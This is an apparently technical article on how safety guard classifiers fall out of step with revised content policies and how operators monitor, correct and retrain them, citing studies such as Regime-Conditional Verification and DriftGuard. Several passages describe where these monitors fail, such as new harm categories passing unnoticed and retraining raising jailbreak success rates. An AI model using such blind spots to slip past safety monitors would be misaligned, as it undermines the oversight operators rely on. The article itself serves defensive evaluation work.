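The same limitation would apply to a comparison between an initial set of rules and a later one. Almost equal scores on items written for each set would show that a classifier can handle the new subjects. But if it was already trained to flag what the later rules prohibit, it could get this result without using the prompt. Equal scores would therefore be compatible with DynaGuard-8B's poor result in the removal probe. Small differences between the two scores would also mean little, since human annotators agreed with BABELSAFE's labels only 81.6% of the time on average.

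An evaluator can turn such a benchmark into a test of policy-following by running each unsafe item again with its rule removed, or replaced by a rule that the item does not break. The researchers' own classifier, BabelGuard-7B, should make this fairly easy because it gives separate verdicts on whether an item is unsafe in general and whether it breaks the rules in the prompt. If the classifier follows the prompt, the second verdict must change when the rule is removed or replaced, though the first can stay the same. An operator who wants to enforce a revised policy should act on the second verdict.

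## Monitoring between evaluations and testing a repair

A full evaluation needs too much labelling to repeat every day, so companies use automatic monitors between evaluations. A monitor might track the block rate, the average score or the wording of incoming messages, and raise an alarm when one of them changes. A policy revision changes none of these, so the company has to relabel and measure again whenever it revises the policy.

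### Why monitors miss a revision

A trained classifier applies the same calculation to every item, so its scores, verdicts and block rate stay the same if the traffic does, however much the policy changes. In the earlier four-cell example, the block rate is 8.35% under both policies, although the number of errors more than doubles.

Researchers call a change in the correct labels "real" concept drift and a change in the inputs alone "virtual" drift. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that real drift cannot be detected without labels if the inputs stay the same. According to *Time to Retrain?* (2024), many methods presented as detecting concept drift work only when the inputs change too, so a company choosing a monitoring product has reason to be wary of the term "concept drift".

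A classifier that receives the policy in its prompt is a partial exception, because the revised text is part of its input and its block rate may move on the day of the change. That movement shows that some verdicts changed, but not whether the new ones are right.

### Using the revision as the trigger

The company knows when it revised its policy, so it doesn't need to infer the change from data. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, 2026) makes this argument for any model whose target comes from a written rule. Suppose a bank's rule marks payments above 5,000 as suspicious, and a revision lowers the limit to 3,000. Only payments between the two amounts get a new label, so the bank can leave the rest of its training data unchanged.

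Lamaakal tested several responses to such revisions on data about payments, incomes, network attacks and academic papers. The table gives averages over all four.

| Response to the revision | Accuracy | Records re-examined | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 0% | 0 s |
| Retrain when a drift detector fires | 87.6% | 28.4% | 441 s |
| Relabel the records linked to the changed part of the rule, then update the model | 92.3% | 14.7% | 179 s |
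| Relabel everything and retrain | 92.8% | 100% | 993 s |

In Lamaakal's study, targeted relabelling was almost as accurate as starting again and took less than a fifth of the time. A hazard policy would benefit less, because people have to decide whether a message is harassment, whereas a computer can check whether a payment exceeds 3,000. Lamaakal acknowledges that rules that require such judgement need more human labelling. The study also reports that re-examining a random 14.7% of the records recovered 71.1% of the affected ones. We would expect about 15%, so that measure may not be a simple count.

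The company can relabel a guard classifier's test set as soon as the new wording is final. It then knows how far the classifier is from the new rules before they take effect, and can decide whether to delay them.

Some changes, such as a new ruling on what an old clause covers, have no revision date. Labelling samples regularly can reveal these changes. In *Case as Judge*, moderators audit logged decisions at irregular intervals and compare them with their own judgement under the current policy.

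Tian and colleagues describe two routine checks on Pinterest's content-labeling model that would also suit a guard classifier. Pinterest scores the model on the newest items in its golden set, where a drop in the score suggests that content has changed. It also reruns the same model and prompt on a fixed, older version of the set, where any change in the score points to a technical fault. Both checks assume a constant policy, so Pinterest has to set new baselines after a policy revision.

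### Watching for traffic the classifier covers poorly

Monitors become useful when traffic shifts towards content the classifier handles badly, although simple ones can miss this too. Suppose newly prohibited items in the four-cell example double from 3% to 6% of traffic, replacing items that are safe under both policies. Missed unsafe items then rise from 3.3% to 6.0% of traffic, but the block rate rises only from 8.35% to 8.59% because the classifier passes most of the newly prohibited items.

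Looking for unusual messages doesn't necessarily help either. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) compares a guard classifier that the security company Sangfor runs for its customers with AdaptiveGuard, a system that retrains when prompts look different from its training data. AdaptiveGuard never reacted to two new categories, misinformation about territorial sovereignty and misinformation about physical harm, because the messages read like ordinary text. Its F1 on the sovereignty category was 18.8%.

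Ming and colleagues therefore monitor the meaning of conversations as well. They convert each conversation to an embedding and calculate its average distance from the ten nearest training examples. They keep conversations that are further away than 99% of the training examples are from their own neighbours, then group similar ones. Staff review any group with at least 30 members. But they say they learn of such gaps mainly from customers, such as a bank that noticed the classifier letting gambling requests through.

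This distance measures how new a subject is to the classifier, not whether the policy on it has changed. If the training data contained hundreds of lock-picking guides labelled safe, a new guide would be close to them and would not stand out, even after the company prohibited such guides.

Xin and colleagues tested a wider set of signals with DriftGuard, their system for monitoring and updating toxicity classifiers. In one test, they trained a classifier on earlier comments from the Civil Comments dataset and ran it on later ones. In the other, they trained it on Jigsaw's data and ran it on DynaHate, a set of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers. The table shows how far some of the signals moved and whether they triggered an alarm.

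| Signal | Needs human labels | Later Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall wording | No | 0.078, no alarm | 0.280, no alarm |
| The classifier's uncertainty | No | +0.007, no alarm | +0.219, alarm |
| Share of comments predicted toxic | No | −0.1 points, no alarm | +16.5 points, alarm |
| Share of comments attacking an identity group | Yes | +3.3 points, alarm | Not available |
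| Missed toxic comments, as a share of all comments | Yes | +1.2 points, alarm | +13.1 points, alarm |

Xin and colleagues conclude that signals tied to specific harms can reveal a problem that overall wording does not. The Civil Comments result supports this, but every signal that triggered an alarm there needed human labels. The label-free signals reacted only to the much larger shift to DynaHate.

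The 0.30 threshold for overall wording was probably too high. It produced no alarm even when the researchers replaced the traffic with a different dataset of deliberately difficult comments. A lower threshold might have caught that shift, but with more false alarms.

In live use, labels for missed comments would arrive late or not at all. Xin and colleagues suggest substitutes, including delayed reviews and disagreement between models, but they tested DriftGuard only on existing datasets and left policy changes for future work.

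### How Regime-Conditional Verification works

Regime-Conditional Verification, from Sandoval and Topcu, estimates which of a classifier's verdicts are wrong under the operator's policy. It uses these estimates both to correct verdicts and to monitor traffic, and it leaves the classifier's weights unchanged. The method has seven steps:

1. Label a sample of items under the operator's policy and record whether each of the classifier's verdicts was right.
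2. Save the classifier's internal state for each item, meaning the numbers it has computed just before giving its verdict. Llama Guard 3 has 4,096 of them.
3. Train one small model, called a probe, on the items with safe verdicts, and another on those with unsafe verdicts. Each probe is a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the numbers into a probability.
4. Calibrate each probe on other labelled items, so that about 80% of the verdicts it rates as 80% likely to be right really are right.
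5. In live use, reverse any verdict that is less than 50% likely to be right.
6. For each kind of verdict, count how many items have an estimate below 50% and how many have one below 95%.
7. Raise an alarm if any of these four counts stays above its normal rate for long enough.

In the last step, the system keeps a running total for each count. Low estimates raise the total and other items lower it, so a brief rise fades but a lasting one eventually crosses the alarm threshold. Sandoval and Topcu measured the normal rates on 2,000 items without drift and set the thresholds by simulating 4,000 streams.

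The separate probes matter because the features that indicate a missed violation may differ from those that indicate a wrongly blocked item. Adherence was higher with separate probes than with a single shared probe in all 60 comparisons. Separate calibration added almost nothing, less than 0.03 points on average.

The test of the correction step closely resembled a policy revision, because the classifiers had learned one policy and GPT-5-Nano's labels followed another. The table gives the results before and after correction, in per cent.

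| Dataset and classifier | Adherence | Missed unsafe items caught | False-positive rate | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama Guard 3 | 86.4 → 92.6 | 70 | 4.9 → 8.0 | 89.2 → 92.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, WildGuard | 90.6 → 93.2 | 38 | 12.0 → 6.7 | 91.7 → 92.3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Beaver | 78.7 → 92.0 | 81 | 1.8 → 8.8 | 81.3 → 91.6 |
| WildGuardMix, Llama Guard 3 | 92.3 → 94.3 | 35 | 4.1 → 2.6 | 95.0 → 94.6 |
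| WildGuardMix, WildGuard | 93.2 → 94.5 | 29 | 3.8 → 2.6 | 98.7 → 95.7 |
| WildGuardMix, Beaver | 89.8 → 93.3 | 55 | 0.5 → 2.8 | 90.3 → 93.8 |

Adherence rose in every case, but WildGuard's disagreement with the human labels on WildGuardMix grew from 1.3% to 4.3%. The probes learned to reproduce GPT-5-Nano's judgements, including any mistakes. An operator who trains probes on a model's labels should therefore test the corrected verdicts against human labels based on the revised policy.

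Operators who use a hosted service usually cannot read the classifier's internal state. Sandoval and Topcu also trained probes on the confidence score alone. For Llama Guard 3 on PKU-SafeRLHF, these probes caught 22% of the unsafe items the classifier had missed, compared with 70% for probes that used the internal state. The classifier had confidently labeled many of the missed items safe, so its score gave little sign of an error.

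The probes also become outdated when the policy changes. In the four-cell example, 0.8% of safe verdicts and 25% of unsafe ones are wrong under the old policy. After the revision, the true rates rise to 3.6% and 32%, but well-calibrated probes trained on the old labels would still estimate 0.8% and 25%. The operator has to relabel a sample under the new policy and retrain the probes before the corrections or the alarms reflect the new policy.

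### How reliable the alarms were

Sandoval and Topcu tested the alarms on Llama Guard 3 with traffic from WildGuardMix. They excluded ten harm categories, including fraud and defamation, from the probes' training data, then injected them one at a time. After 2,000 ordinary items, the injected category's share rose steadily from zero to 30% over the next 19,000.

The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, ten for each category, at a median injected share of 11.5%. By that point, about 7,300 items had arrived since the injection began, roughly 420 of them from the new category. The researchers also adapted two existing monitors for comparison. Score-KS compares the distribution of recent scores with an earlier one, and ATC counts low-confidence items.

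| Monitor | Runs with an alarm | Median injected share at the alarm | False alarms in clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regime-Conditional Verification | 100 of 100 | 11.5% | 14 of 90 |
| Score-KS | 100 of 100 | 13.4% | 0 of 90 |
| ATC | Not reported | Not reported | 90 of 90 |

Score-KS needed about 1,200 more items to raise its alarm, but it raised no false alarms. Many operators would prefer this tradeoff, since each alarm means collecting several hundred labels. ATC's result reflects its settings more than the method, because a stricter setting cut its false alarms to 8 of 90. The 90 clean runs were variations on a single stream, so false-alarm rates could differ on other traffic.

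The policy stayed the same throughout this experiment, so the alarms detected a shift in traffic, not staleness. The injected categories were new to the probes, but Llama Guard 3 may have learned about some of them in its own training. A category newly added in a revision could be harder to detect. Real traffic may also change suddenly, or in several ways at once. Sandoval and Topcu did not test the method on a live product.

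Something may be wrong even when the monitors raise no alarm. In another experiment, the researchers injected several categories in succession and treated each as normal traffic after repairing the probes. In two of the five sequences, a later category reached its full 30% share without triggering an alarm. Nobody labelled any items in those two cases, so the researchers could not tell whether the injection had done any harm. Operators should therefore label a small random sample on a fixed schedule, even when there are no alarms.

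### Repairing the probes

After an alarm, the operator labels 300 recent items to update the probes and another 300 to test the update. The update passes if recall is no more than 5 points lower than before the drift and the false-positive rate is no more than 5 points higher. If it fails, the operator adds 300 training labels at a time, up to 1,200, and tries again after each addition. If no update passes, the operator fine-tunes the classifier.

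This procedure repaired 79 of 100 episodes, 64 of them at the first attempt. The median episode, counting both successes and failures, used 600 labels, including the test items. With as many labels as the dataset could supply, the number of repairs rose only to 87, so a shortage of labels does not explain most of the failures.

The term "repaired" overstates the result, because recall improved in only 44 of the 79 episodes, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8. An update could pass without improving anything if recall had originally dropped by less than 5 points.

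The noise in blocks of 300 labels, described earlier, is about the size of the tolerance. With a standard error of 5 points, an update that fully restored recall would fail about one time in six, and an update that left recall 10 points too low would pass just as often. If an operator tries up to four updates on the same 300 items, a bad update is also more likely to pass by luck.

### Retraining the classifier

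Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 in one of the episodes that the probes had failed to repair. They used 480 labelled items and repeated the training with five random seeds. The table shows the results on a larger test set of 2,820 items, where a system needed recall of at least 76.1% and a false-positive rate of at most 6.9%.

| System | Recall | False-positive rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
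| Original classifier | 76.4% | 4.7% | Pass |
| Original classifier with updated probes | 78.4% | 3.3% | Pass |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 80.3% to 85.2% | 6.5% to 8.5% | Fails for four of five seeds |
| Fine-tuned classifier with updated probes | 79.2% | 3.3% | Pass for all five seeds |

Fine-tuning raised recall by about 6 points but usually blocked too much harmless content. Adding probes fixed the overblocking but lost part of the recall gain. The final system caught only about five more of the 573 unsafe items than the original classifier with probes.

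The original classifier also passed this larger test, even without probes, so the fine-tuning was unnecessary by the study's own standard. It had seemed necessary only because of the small test set. Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that the trial does not show a need for fine-tuning.

Xin and colleagues report larger gains from retraining. Their method selects 800 labelled examples, mostly toxic comments the classifier is likely to miss, plus some harmless comments it is likely to flag and some borderline ones. Recall rose from 84.5% to 87.8% on the later Civil Comments and from 71.1% to 85.2% on DynaHate.

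The published figures imply that the false-positive rate on Civil Comments stayed at about 21%, so that gain seems to have involved no tradeoff. On DynaHate, the rate rose from about 63% to 71%. The retrained classifier labeled 60% of the DynaHate comments correctly, compared with about 55% if it had flagged every comment.

Some of the gain on DynaHate may come from a lower threshold. The researchers tuned the original classifier's threshold on Jigsaw data, but they tuned the retrained classifier's threshold on DynaHate examples to reach 85% recall where possible. They did not report results for the original classifier with a retuned threshold. An operator should include that comparison when testing a retrained classifier, because changing a threshold takes much less work than retraining.

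Retraining can also damage categories that the revision did not change. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) found that training WildGuard on general instructions raised the success rate of attacks in 14 of 22 harm categories, and the overall rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. Some categories appear to contain only 10 to 16 prompts, so a rise of 20 or 30 percentage points could come from two or three prompts, but the overall increase is harder to dismiss.

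Attempts to reduce false positives can also lower recall. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) added harmless training examples that contained alarming words and penalised changes to the scores of harmless items. This halved a retrained guard model's false-positive rate on XSTest to 4.8%, but recall on persuasion fell by 13 points.

### An acceptance test

Ming and colleagues release a retrained classifier at Sangfor only if its F1 is at least 95% on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. This rule is a sensible start because it checks old and new content separately, but it needs two changes for a policy revision.

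Recall and the false-positive rate should have separate limits. On a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe items, a classifier that caught every violation and also flagged 10% of the harmless items would have an F1 just above 95%. A company that had added an exemption to its policy might find that false-positive rate unacceptable.

The evaluator should compare each new version with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous version. Four successive losses of 4 points would each pass Sangfor's rule but add up to 16 points. When Sangfor added gambling to its classifier, F1 on OpenAI's moderation dataset fell from 77.8% to 73.8%, although most of that loss disappeared in the next version.

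Setting limits for each cell turns the four-cell example into a test. The two repairs below are invented, and the percentages are flag rates except in the last row.

| Part of the test | Before | Repair A | Repair B | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly prohibited | 10% | 80% | 80% | At least 75% |
| Newly permitted | 85% | 15% | 85% | At most 20% |
| Unsafe under both | 90% | 88% | 88% | At least 85% |
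| Safe under both | 2% | 2.5% | 2.5% | At most 3% |
| Overall accuracy | 94.1% | 96.3% | 95.6% | None |

Repair B never applies the new exemption, yet its overall accuracy is only 0.7 points below Repair A's. A company that checked only overall accuracy could easily release it.

The limits in the table are examples, and policy staff should choose their own according to how serious each error is. They should do this before anyone sees the results. The full test should then cover the following:

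- Each new or widened clause, with clear violations, borderline ones and harmless near neighbours.
- Each narrowed or removed clause, with content that the old policy prohibited and the new one permits.
- Each unchanged category, scored separately, because an overall score can hide a serious loss in a small one.
- A random sample of ordinary traffic, for the false-positive rate.
- The category codes, if other software acts on them.

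The evaluator should run the old and repaired classifiers on the same items. Zhao and colleagues scored their classifier separately on rules from before and after a policy update, and F1 on AI responses was almost identical (0.66 and 0.67). But they measured both scores after the update, so the comparison could not show whether the classifier had become worse on the older rules.

Suppose the evaluator tests 300 items that are unsafe under both policies. The repaired classifier misses 9 that the old one caught and catches 3 that the old one missed, so recall is 2 points lower. The 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of about 4.3 points to a gain of 0.3. The repair would satisfy a 5-point limit on lost recall, since the whole interval is within that limit.

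In a category with 30 items, each item changes the score by more than 3 points, which is too coarse for a 5-point limit. Estimating a recall of about 80% to within 5 points takes roughly 250 unsafe items. Few companies can label that many for every category, so they should use most of their labels on the categories where a miss would do the most harm and report the results for the others as uncertain.

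Nobody should use the test items to train the classifier, set its thresholds or choose between repair attempts. If a repair fails and the developer tries again, the evaluator should test the final version on at least some fresh items.

### Choosing a response

The size of the gap and the kind of content behind it should determine what the company does next.

| What the measurement shows | Response to consider first | Main drawback |
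|---|---|---|
| Few flipped items in traffic, and mild errors | Wait for the next planned retraining | Known errors continue |
| Rare but serious new violations | Human review | Reviewers see only what a search finds |
| Frequent errors, with access to internal states | Correct verdicts with probes | Probes copy mistakes in the labels |
| Frequent errors that correction does not fix | Retrain the classifier | Unchanged categories may get worse |

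Waiting can let through many more unsafe items even when a revision affects little traffic. At the error rates in the four-cell example, a product that handles a million items a day would let through 25,500 more unsafe items every day.

The amount of human review needed depends on how common the content is. If a search could find all 2,700 missed violations per 100,000 items, and a third of its results were real violations, reviewers would read 8,100 items. For a rule that only 20 items per 100,000 break, the same search would give them 60 items to read. Reviewers could also look for newly permitted content among the blocked items, but they would read about ten items for each one they released.

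Correcting verdicts takes a few hundred to several thousand labels and very little computing power. It also requires access to the classifier's internal states, which must contain features that distinguish the newly prohibited content, even if the classifier's own verdicts don't reflect them. The operator can check for these features with a small trial before paying for more labels. If the product uses a library of labelled cases, as CaseLaw does, moderators can update the affected labels instead.

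Retraining may be faster than companies expect. Ming and colleagues report that Sangfor's automated process, running on eight high-end processors, takes 16 to 24 hours per threat, including about two hours of staff time. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours. In two months, the automated process handled 14 of 15 new threats and failed on an attack in a language with little training data. These figures are Sangfor's own.

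A company that retrains a classifier on all its old labels, with a few new examples added, may teach it the old policy again. *ARGUS* (2026), a system for moderating advertisements, starts an update with new examples and only about 40% of the historical data, because old labels that mark newly prohibited ads as acceptable could outweigh the new ones. A later stage challenges the outdated labels.
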